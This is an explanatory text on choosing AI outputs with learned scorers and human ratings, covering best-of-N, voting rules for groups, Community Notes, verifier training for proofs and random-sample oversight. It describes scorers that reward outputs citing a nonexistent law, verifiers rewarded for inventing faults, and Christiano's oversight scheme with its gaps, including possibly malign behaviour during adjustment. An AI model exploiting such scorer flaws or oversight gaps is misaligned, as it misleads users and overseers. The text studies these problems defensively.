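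According to both papers, plain best-of-N can fail when N is too large, which fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the candidates whose scores fall in a fixed top fraction. With 64 candidates and a fraction of one sixteenth, the system returns one of the top four. Generating more candidates makes the top fraction more precise without making the selection stricter.

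In the false-law example, picking at random from the top sixteenth of 256 emails gives an expected quality of about 0.7 standard deviations above the ordinary average. Plain best-of-N peaks at about 0.6 and falls to −0.82 when it chooses from all 256 emails. The random pick still returns a false-law email about one time in six, but the other picks are good enough to make up for it.

Picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the outputs, ranked by score, is hard to beat when the pool is large. Any rule that gives higher-scoring outputs a better chance, including soft best-of-N, is equivalent to choosing a top fraction at random and then picking at random within it. On average, such a rule can't do better than always using the best fraction. But finding that fraction requires measuring true quality, as does finding the best N or k.

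## Whose ratings count when people disagree?

So far, an email's true quality has meant the average grade that a large group of similar raters would give it. That definition works when raters mostly want the same thing. When they don't, averaging is only one of several ways to choose the best email, and another way can lead to a different choice.

Suppose ten tenants share the broken boiler and want to send the landlord one letter. Six want to apply pressure, and four mainly fear a rent rise. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same grades.

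| Letter | Grade from each of the six | Grade from each of the four | Average | First choices | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Firm | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Friendly | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 4 | 6 |

The firm letter has the highest average grade and the threatening letter has the most first choices. The friendly letter is the least objectionable, because nobody grades it below 6. To choose one, the tenants have to decide how much the strength of a preference counts and whether six people may override four, which they can't settle by studying the letters more closely.

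Training a single scorer on their pooled ratings makes that decision implicitly, and the result depends on the format of the ratings. A scorer trained on the grades learns the averages and ranks the firm letter highest. A Bradley-Terry model trained on choices between letters ranks the threatening one highest, because that letter wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Its scores for the three letters are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Ten identical tenants who were all slightly unsure would have produced the same scores, so the scores don't show that there were two groups.

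The mix of raters matters just as much. If the stored ratings came from four bold tenants and six fearful ones, both scorers would pick the friendly letter. A person who judged 1,000 pairs also counts a hundred times as much as one who judged ten, unless the developer corrects for this.

### Predicting each person's view separately

A system can instead predict how each person would rate a candidate and combine the predictions with an explicit rule. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They object that the usual methods treat people's preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static".

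Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters used the opinions to generate 16 candidate statements for the group. A reward model then used one person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with one candidate. It could do this for anyone who had written an opinion, even if they had never rated anything.

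A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one number:

W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied people. With α = 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest value in the group. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. For the tenants' grades, the firm letter still leads the friendly one at α = 2, by 6.45 to 6.36, but at α = 3 the friendly letter leads by 6.35 to 6.28. The tenants would still have to agree on α, but they could see it and argue about it.

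More than 70% of the time, people preferred the system's statements to those of a language model that had only received instructions. Much of that lead came from fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements. In Bakker and colleagues' statistical model, this fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5, and choosing the best of 16 statements multiplied them by a further 1.13.

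To check that the statements reflected the group, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied person. This is probably because every candidate was already a compromise, so the candidates differed little in whom they pleased. The tenants' three letters differ much more in this respect.

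### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned this into a larger system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows.

1. About five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A fine-tuned language model reads the opinions and writes 16 group statements.
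3. A smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on earlier participants' rankings, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks one statement.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four finalists. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
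6. The participants criticise the winner in writing. The machine produces revised statements in the same way, the participants rank those, and they finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In each round, then, predicted votes reduce 64 statements to four, and votes that people actually cast decide among the four.

The reason for the change from welfare functions to rankings was that a welfare function assumes one person's 9 means the same as another's, so a participant can gain influence by exaggerating. A ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but also loses the fact that four tenants strongly dislike the threatening letter.

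The Schulze method counts how many voters prefer each candidate to each of the others. A candidate that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because the results form a loop. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its narrowest win. A reaches C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A beats B directly with a strength of 7, while B reaches A through C with a strength of only 5, so A also ranks above B and wins.

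Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this type because a language model often writes several versions of the same statement. If there were two nearly identical threatening letters and the six bold tenants split evenly between them, counting only first choices would give each letter three votes, and the friendly letter would win with four. Under the Schulze method, both threatening letters would still beat the friendly one by 6 to 4, so one of them would win.

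### How well it worked

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

The human mediators were not professionals, and the machine's statements benefited from being about 20 words longer. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference between the two sets in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So this comparison is better evidence that the machine writes well than that it is fairer than a human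 mediator.

A separate analysis measured fairness by comparing each statement's text with the opinions of the majority and the minority. On average, 29% of a divided group was in the minority, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the participants wrote their criticisms.

The researchers also tested whether the trained predictor was necessary by comparing it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that received instructions but no training on the participants' rankings. The trained predictor did better. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the training on people's preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might do as well without that training.

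The same 2026 paper reports that the simulated election increased groups' endorsement of the machine's statements more than any other part of the machine did. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning the writer had mattered more. The two systems differ in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of this benefit another service would get from predicted votes alone.

### Protecting a minority from the voting rule

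The Schulze method would send the tenants' threatening letter because it beats each of the others by 6 to 4. The four tenants' grade of 2 does not affect the result. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule like this is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else.

In one example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins. The protection against near-copies makes this worse, because it gives the 99 neutral statements no more weight than a single one.

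They propose the proportional veto core, a requirement that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the available statements to it. The statements that no group can block form the core. A group of only 2% of the voters could block the insult, because its members all prefer 99% of the statements to the insult and blocking requires more than 98%.

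Applied to the tenants, the requirement gives a clear answer:

- The four tenants are 40% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the letters. They prefer two of the three to the threatening letter and can block it.
- The six need more than 40%. They prefer two of the three to the friendly letter and can block that.
- Neither group can block the firm letter, because each prefers only one letter to it.

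That leaves the letter that nobody ranked first.

The answer depends on which letters the model wrote. If eight of the ten letters were threatening and the tenants saw no difference between those eight, the four tenants could no longer block them, and the other six could block the remaining two letters. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence and say voters must find the mix of candidates broadly acceptable. A developer who adopts a veto rule therefore has to watch what the model tends to write as well as how the votes are counted.

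They tested several rules with simulated voters. The language model gpt-5-mini simulated 100 people with different backgrounds and ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table shows the winners' average distance from the core. A value of 0 means no group could block the winner, and 0.05 means no group could block it if blocking required five percentage points more of the statements.

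| Rule | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| A veto rule | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Borda count | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Most first choices | 0.087 | 0.034 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.018 |

The Schulze method did about ten times worse than the veto rule, but its winners were only half a percentage point from the core on average, and it rarely went badly wrong in these simulations. The stronger part of the objection is that nothing prevents it from going badly wrong in a particular case. Chooi and colleagues make the same point about the finding that the Habermas Machine gives minorities their due weight, which holds only on average.

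The Borda count gives a statement one point for every statement that a voter ranks below it. If everyone compares every pair, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pooled choices ranks the statements in the same order. The implicit rule in an ordinary reward model is therefore fairly good by this measure, provided that the stored ratings come from the people the decision affects, which they usually don't.

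In another experiment, a GPT model wrote its own common-ground statements on abortion for a group of simulated conservative voters. Its statements averaged 0.28 when it knew only the topic and had to rely on a general idea of what people want, and 0.11 when it had descriptions of the voters. A statement picked at random from the group's own scored 0.18, and the one chosen by the veto rule scored 0.001. The results might differ with real voters.

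The machine's developers, Tessler and colleagues, have not answered the veto proposal directly, but their 2026 paper, published shortly before it, describes the machine's statements as proposals that participants can criticise and then approve or reject. They also say that a service could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. This answers the worry that a majority's statement becomes binding, but it doesn't fully protect the minority, because participants see only the finalists and a minority cannot bring back a statement that the predicted votes have already eliminated.

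*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiment, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation, and is less concerned with how ratings are counted. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other. Its developers concede that this gives up some of the trust and empathy that can grow in face-to-face discussion, though it also frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear.

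### A simulated jury for fact-checks

The Habermas Machine needs a written opinion from every participant. The social network X has enough past ratings to predict people's votes without written opinions. In X's Community Notes system, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By October 2024, users had contributed 1.28 million notes and 78.8 million ratings.

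X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, its algorithm fits a formula to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and doesn't ask anyone about their politics. If people with one viewpoint like a note and people with the opposite viewpoint don't, the algorithm attributes the difference to the note's slant, and the note's own score stays low.

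Suppose the baseline plus generosity is 0.4 for every rater, and viewpoints are either 1 or −1. Nine raters with viewpoint 1 call a note helpful (1), and one with viewpoint −1 calls it unhelpful (0). The average rating is 0.9. To fit these ratings, score + slant must equal 0.6 for the nine raters and score − slant must equal −0.4 for the other, so the score is only 0.1. A second note that averages 0.9 among raters of each viewpoint gets a score of 0.5. X displays notes that score above 0.4, so only the second appears.

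For roughly nine in ten posts that attract a note, none of the notes ever meets this standard. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tried to address this by having a model combine a post's existing notes into a new one that both camps would accept.

For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing notes. A second model, trained on a dataset of 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, predicted how individual raters would judge each candidate. It represented each rater by two numbers, one for generosity and one for viewpoint. From these numbers and the texts of the post and the note, it estimated the probability of each of the three possible ratings.

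The system then drew a random jury from the raters in the store and simulated each juror's vote by drawing a rating at random according to that juror's probabilities. Using each juror's most likely rating would have made the results too favourable. If every juror had a 60% chance of saying "helpful" and a 20% chance of giving each of the other two answers, the whole jury would say "helpful", for an average of 1, whereas random draws give about 0.7. On past notes, drawing votes at random reduced the average error in the final score from 0.16 to 0.09.

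X's formula turned the simulated votes into a score for each candidate. The system discarded candidates that were argumentative or speculative, that added new links, or that exceeded 280 characters, then returned the highest-scoring one left.

On past posts, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest score from real raters 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing. When there were four or more notes to choose from, the jury succeeded 49% of the time. Choosing among 100 summaries of the same few notes is presumably harder.

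De and colleagues then asked 42 people, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller test, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a random candidate from the same model 61.5% of the time.

The second figure isolates the simulated jury's contribution, which is modest. Most of the lead over existing notes evidently came from combining them. In the jointly normal model, winning 61.5% of the time after choosing from 100 candidates implies a correlation of about 0.16 with one person's preference. The same calculation gave 0.28 for WebGPT. Some of that gap is expected, because the jury is used to find notes that both camps accept rather than notes that any one person likes best.

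The test also shows why a predicted score shouldn't decide what to display. The researchers included only posts for which the simulated jury had given the Supernote a score above 0.4, X's threshold for displaying a note. When they applied X's formula to the real participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, which was better than the existing notes' 0.24 but still too low for X to display. Choosing the top score from 100 candidates, then keeping only the posts where that score was high, tends to inflate the predicted scores. The participants' scores are rough too, since only about five people rated each note.

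De and colleagues suggest that a live system could post a Supernote as soon as its predicted score passed a threshold. X still has human raters decide which notes to display. In July 2025 it announced a pilot that let AI programs write any number of notes but not vote for them.

### What a predicted vote lacks

With predicted votes, nobody has to read 64 statements, and people who would never vote can still influence the result. But casting a vote does more than show what somebody prefers.

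One difference between the Habermas Machine and Supernotes is consent. Participants in the Habermas Machine knew an algorithm was writing the statements, and they wrote their opinions for that purpose. The people on a Supernotes jury had rated other notes on other posts, but nobody asked them to judge this one, and the system could draw a rater who had since left X. This matters more if the platform then tells readers that people with different views found the note helpful, because none of those people has read it.

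People can also change their minds, which is hard to predict from their old opinions. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of the rounds. Across three sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. The revision depended on criticisms that participants wrote after the machine had predicted the first set of votes.

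Supernotes describes each rater with two numbers, one for viewpoint and one for generosity. It would predict the same vote for a nurse and an accountant with the same two numbers, even on a post about hospital staffing, where the nurse might know that the note was wrong.

Prediction errors can also reduce the weight of a person's vote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Suppose the tenants are choosing between two letters, and the model predicts the six tenants' votes with 95% accuracy but the four tenants' with only 70%. A wrong prediction cancels a right one, so a person whose vote the model predicts with accuracy p counts on average for 2p − 1 votes. The six then count for 5.4 votes and the four for 1.6. The minority's share of the vote falls from 40% to 23%, even though the rule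 treats everyone equally.

Someone who cast a vote can check it and complain if the count is wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest giving participants a similar check by showing them how the model ranked the statements on their behalf and letting them correct the ranking. The model could also ask a person for more detail when it is unsure. Either change would help the four tenants, who could see that the model had them voting for the threatening letter and object before anyone sent it. The jurors in Supernotes don't know that votes were cast on their behalf, so these changes wouldn't help them.

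## When should people be asked again?

Suppose the tenants' service switches to a newer language model. The service's scorer learned from ratings of the old model's letters, which often rambled or contradicted themselves. The new model rarely does either, but it sometimes cites a real law that doesn't cover boilers. Nobody has rated a letter like that, so the scorer hasn't learned to mark it down.

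Stored ratings can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Tenants may start asking about evictions instead of repairs. A new law may change the repair deadline, so letters people rated highly last year now give bad advice. Or the letters may become so technical that the original raters can't judge them.

These changes need different remedies. For new requests and new kinds of error, the service can add ratings to the store. After a change in the law, it also has to remove or correct the old ratings, because a scorer trained on both sets would learn a mixture of two standards. If the letters have become too hard to judge, more ratings from the same people won't help. The service then needs lawyers or some way to make the judging easier.

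### How much accuracy scorers lose

The best measurements concern new models and new questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a mostly newer, strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. They then trained judge models to tell the right answer from the wrong one in a pair. They used three base models and three training methods, for a total of nine judges for each group of answers.

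All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's answers. Eight of the nine judges trained on the strong group's answers did worse on the weak group's. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from judging answers unlike those a judge was trained on, rather than from strong answers being harder to judge.

When judges were trained on the strong group's answers instead, their accuracy on those answers improved in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The new judges were also nearly as good as the old ones on the weak group's answers, and sometimes better, so a service wouldn't need to keep both. For two of the three base models, training an old judge further on new answers worked almost as well as training a new judge from scratch.

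Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models. This may be partly because a judge has already learned the right answers to the questions it trained on. Singh and colleagues took their labels from an answer key, so their study doesn't show how quickly judges of taste become outdated, only how judges of correctness do.

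A stronger model's mistakes can also be harder to spot, even for a judge with no special training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to reason consistently from an early mistake.

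This greatly affects selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17% of them, 53% are right, compared with 50% when choosing at random. In the same study, GPT-4o added little when judging the strongest models' answers, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did about as well. Current judges are much better than these, but the models they judge have also become much better.

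*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some reason for optimism about models checking their own work. Three leading models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and their verdicts on individual steps agreed with human annotators more often than the steps were correct. Approving every step would have made these two rates equal, so the models must have flagged more real errors than correct steps.

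### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a system that repeatedly renewed its own ratings as its proofs improved. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. A language model wrote proofs for them, and mathematical experts graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

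They used these grades to train a verifier, a judge model that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a grade. Its reward was

1 − |verifier's grade − experts' grade|

If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the reward was 0.5. (The verifier got nothing if its report didn't follow the required format.)

This reward depends only on the grade, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full reward even if it has invented the faults. The experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's score, so a correct grade with invented faults could get no reward.

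The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the second model, whose scores had also been part of the training reward, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The verifier then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. The model also had to grade its own proofs. A flawed proof received no reward if the model called it perfect, but could receive up to 0.24 out of 1 if the model described its faults accurately.

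As the writer improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier sometimes missed them. At first people labelled the new proofs, with several verifier reports on each proof to point them to possible faults. Later, the system labelled proofs automatically:

1. The verifier examines the same proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the second model checks the report several times, and the report counts if most of those checks confirm it.
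3. If enough confirmed reports give the proof the lowest grade that any report gave it, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no report of a fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

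### Searching with 64 checks per proof

The finished system combined selection with revision. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It kept the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight of the reports from its checks, favouring reports of faults. It wrote a revised proof from each of these 512 pairs and added the new proofs to the pool. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

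Experts then graded the proofs with the highest scores. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified real faults in its own proof.

A service could therefore ask for an expert's review only when no proof passes every check. But because the experts saw only the final picks, their grades don't show whether the search discarded better proofs.

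Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if each check has a reasonable chance of finding the fault. If each check misses a particular fault 95% of the time, a flawed proof passes all 64 about 4% of the time, and this rises to 53% if each check misses the fault 99% of the time. More checks would not help if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of fault.

### Do later labels still carry human judgement?

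The later labels still depend indirectly on human judgement. The first verifier learned what a rigorous proof looks like from experts' grades, and the second model learned what counts as a real fault from experts' judgements of the verifier's reports. The system uses what both models learned to label new proofs. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the system can correctly label some proofs that the verifier would misjudge on a single reading.

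Low grades are more trustworthy than grades of 1, because a low grade comes with a specific fault that a person can check, while a 1 means only that the models found no fault. If both models overlook some kind of error, the procedure labels proofs containing it as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them. People who have time to check only a few automatic labels should therefore mostly check the 1s.

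Automatic relabelling also suits mathematics better than most subjects. The standard for a valid proof hardly changes, so more checking can replace new human opinions. With the boiler emails, 64 checks by a scorer that favours firm letters would reliably measure the scorer's preference but would not show that tenants now prefer a gentler tone.

### Checking machine labels in batches

People can stay involved without reading every item. In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models labeled proofs and people decided which groups of labels to trust. Each group, called a slice, contained proofs from one source of problems, one method of generating proofs and one language model.

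Yang and colleagues used three language models to judge each proof five times in total, and kept a proof only if all five judgements agreed. People then checked samples from each slice in three rounds, covering about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of it. The machine labels had to match the human ones at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. If a slice failed any round, the researchers threw all of it away.

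They accepted 18 of 30 slices, in which machine and human labels agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours. They estimated that labelling the whole training set of 20,904 proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

The samples were small, with a minimum of 30 proofs per slice. If people agree with 27 of 30 labels, the true rate of agreement could easily be as low as 80%. The procedure also excludes from the store any proofs on which the judges disagree, as well as the 12 slices where machine labels were unreliable. These tend to be the proofs for which human ratings would add the most information. A service with money left over could pay people to label some of them.

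The comparison with an older collection shows why variety matters. Dekoninck and colleagues had trained a small judge on human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on their own data and tested both judges on both collections.

| Judge | Accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus | Accuracy on the ProofVerifier test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 70.8% | 71.6% |
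| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Trained on ProofVerifier data | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Each judge did best on the kind of proof it had trained on. Training on the human-labelled store made a judge worse than the untrained model on the other collection, while training on the more varied store helped on both. Accuracy also fell when Yang and colleagues removed variety from their data, and it fell most when they used fewer methods of generating proofs. But using fewer methods also removed over half of the data, so the loss of variety may not explain the whole drop.

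### Rating a random sample of live decisions

All these methods rely on someone noticing that the scorer has fallen behind. Paul Christiano proposed a routine called counterfactual oversight that would detect this automatically. He describes it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital.

After the system makes a decision, a random draw that it cannot predict determines whether people will rate that decision. The ratings go into the training data, and training continues for as long as the system is in use.

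When the system acts, people might later rate any of its decisions, and nothing about the request reveals which. The rated decisions are therefore a fair sample of all of them, including those with new requests and new kinds of error. If the system does well on the rated decisions, it must be doing equally well on the rest, apart from sampling error.

Other ways of collecting ratings lack this property. If people rated only letters written on Mondays, a scorer could learn what works on Mondays. If tenants chose which letters to rate, the store would mostly contain letters that made someone very happy or very angry.

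A service that sends 10,000 letters a day and has people rate 1% of them would need 100 ratings a day, which would cost $10 at ten cents each. If raters found 90% of those letters acceptable, the true share among all the day's letters would probably be between 84% and 96%. A week of ratings would narrow the margin to about two percentage points either way, enough to detect a moderate decline soon after a change of model.

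Live decisions are also a good place to look for overrated outputs, because selection concentrates them there. In the earlier false-law example, only 1% of the candidate emails cited a law that doesn't exist, but the scorer ranked those above all others. With 64 candidates per request, 47% of the emails it chose cited a nonexistent law. A rater who read 20 random candidates would have an 18% chance of seeing such an email, while a rater who read 20 chosen emails would almost certainly see one.

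Ratings of chosen emails alone can't show whether a better candidate was available. For some of the sampled requests, the service should also have people rate a few candidates the scorer rejected.

### What random ratings miss

Rating a random sample of outputs is a poor way to catch rare disasters. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is bad enough to make a tenant lose their home, and people rate 1% of letters. They would see such a letter only about once in every million. By then about 100 tenants would have received one, including the tenant whose letter was rated, because the rating comes after the letter is sent.

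Christiano addresses this limit in *Low stakes alignment*, where he separates problems that continual retraining can handle from those it can't. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average performance over a long period is important. The total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, should then be at most roughly

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a new rating, and T is the total number of decisions. The total loss grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T increases.

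For example, if ρ is 1 and we ignore any constant factor, a service that takes 100 letters to learn from a rating has a limit of 100,000 after a million letters, or 0.1 per letter. If it takes 1,000 letters to learn, the limit is 1 per letter, which guarantees nothing because no letter can do more harm than that. Retraining quickly therefore helps a lot. But if a single letter could do 1,000 times as much harm, the limit would be 1,000 times as high, and the service would need protection that works before a letter goes out, such as a threshold for declining to answer or the penalties for unfamiliar outputs described earlier.

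The formula has been proven only for systems simpler than neural networks, although Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. The formula also assumes that the ratings are right. He notes that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand, even if no single step is a disaster. Random sampling would select some of those steps for rating, but the raters might approve them all.

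A scorer may also behave badly while it is adjusting to a change. Wei Dai makes this point about Christiano's scheme in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and adds that the behaviour might even be malign.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A random sample is good for measuring performance but inefficient for training, because most ratings confirm what the scorer already predicts. Active learning instead picks the questions whose answers should improve the scorer most.

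A common approach is to ask about the pair of answers whose difference in quality is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this can waste ratings. If the scorer is very unsure how much better one letter is, but quite sure that it is better, a person's choice adds little. They therefore propose asking about the pair with the highest value of

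margin of error − size of the estimated gap

Suppose the scorer has these estimates for three pairs of letters.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Possible range | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

Pair 1 has the widest range, but all of it is above zero, so the better letter is clear. Pair 3 has the smallest gap, but the scorer's estimate of it is already precise. The rule picks pair 2, where the winner is still in doubt and new ratings would improve the scorer most.

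Zhao and Jun show how many ratings this can save in a simple case. The scorer must learn the effects of d unrelated features, all of which make a clear difference except one, which has a small effect of size ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs a number of ratings proportional to d/ε², because it estimates every effect as precisely as the smallest one requires. The new rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report better results than earlier methods on real preference data, including when the scorer was used to choose the best of N answers.

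Their theory is about putting every pair in the right order, and it assumes no exact ties. Selection mainly depends on getting the best candidates right, so a service should not collect many ratings to decide which of two poor letters is worse. It should also keep ratings of pairs chosen for their difficulty separate from ratings of the random sample. The random sample is still needed to measure performance, because the difficult pairs would make the scorer look worse than it is.

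### Finding the best few candidates

The same idea can guide people rating the candidates for one request. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to find the best few items on a limited budget, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons between two items.

Ratings take little effort and quickly show which items are promising, but they can't separate two very good ones, since both get a thumbs-up. Comparisons can, but they are wasteful at the start, when two random items may both be poor. Before each question, the method estimates how much quality the current shortlist might lose by including or leaving out the wrong items. It then selects the question expected to reduce the uncertainty behind that loss the most per unit of effort.

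Goldberger and Rudi tested this with simulated evaluators who were right 75% of the time when rating and 85% when comparing. A comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating, and the budget covered four ratings per item. The method spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, starting with nearly all items and then narrowing to the leaders. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons between items near the shortlist cutoff.

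Using ratings alone lost 1.3 to 16 times as much quality as the mixture. A simpler plan, which spent the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons, came fairly close to the mixture. It did worse in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and slightly better in the other two. A service could therefore get much of the benefit without choosing between a rating and a comparison before every question.

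A rule that looked only one question ahead did worse in 23 of the 24 settings. It gives a question no value unless the answer could immediately change the shortlist, so it undervalues questions that would show where to look next. All of these tests used simulated evaluators, and real people may share biases that those evaluators lacked.

### Letting a scorer make the shortlist

Rating 64 candidates even once each is a lot of work. A scorer can make the first cut at almost no cost, and people can then choose among the survivors. The Habermas Machine worked this way, with participants voting on four finalists. For the boiler email, a scorer could cut 64 candidates to 4 for three people to grade. That would take 12 ratings instead of 192, or six minutes of labour instead of 96.

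The jointly normal model gives a rough estimate of how much quality this loses. As before, the correlation between two raters' grades is 0.3, and gains are in standard deviations of quality. The table compares a fairly good scorer with a weak one.

| How the email is chosen from 64 | New ratings | Gain if r = 0.55 | Gain if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 0 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| Three people grade the scorer's top 4 | 12 | 1.67 | 1.30 |
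| Three people grade the scorer's top 16 | 48 | 1.78 | 1.63 |
| Three people grade all 64 | 192 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

With the better scorer, 12 ratings give about 95% of the gain from 192. Grading the top 16 does slightly better than grading everything, because the choice then uses both the scorer's evidence and the raters'. Even with the weak scorer, 12 ratings of its top four emails gain about as much as 48 ratings of 16 unsorted emails, which gained 1.32 in the earlier table.

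By the same model, a shortlist of four includes the best email only about 40% of the time with the better scorer and 20% with the weak one. A shortlist of 16 includes it about 75% and 50% of the time. The average gain from the shorter list is still high because it nearly always contains some other good email, and three raters reading all 64 would often miss the best one too.

These figures assume that the scorer's errors are random. The scorer might instead rank every email that cites the false law above all the others. If one email in 100 cites it, such emails will rarely take more than one or two of the four places, and raters who check the law can reject them. If one in ten does, they will fill all four places about 89% of the time. The raters can then only choose between bad emails, unless the service lets them reject the whole shortlist and ask for more.

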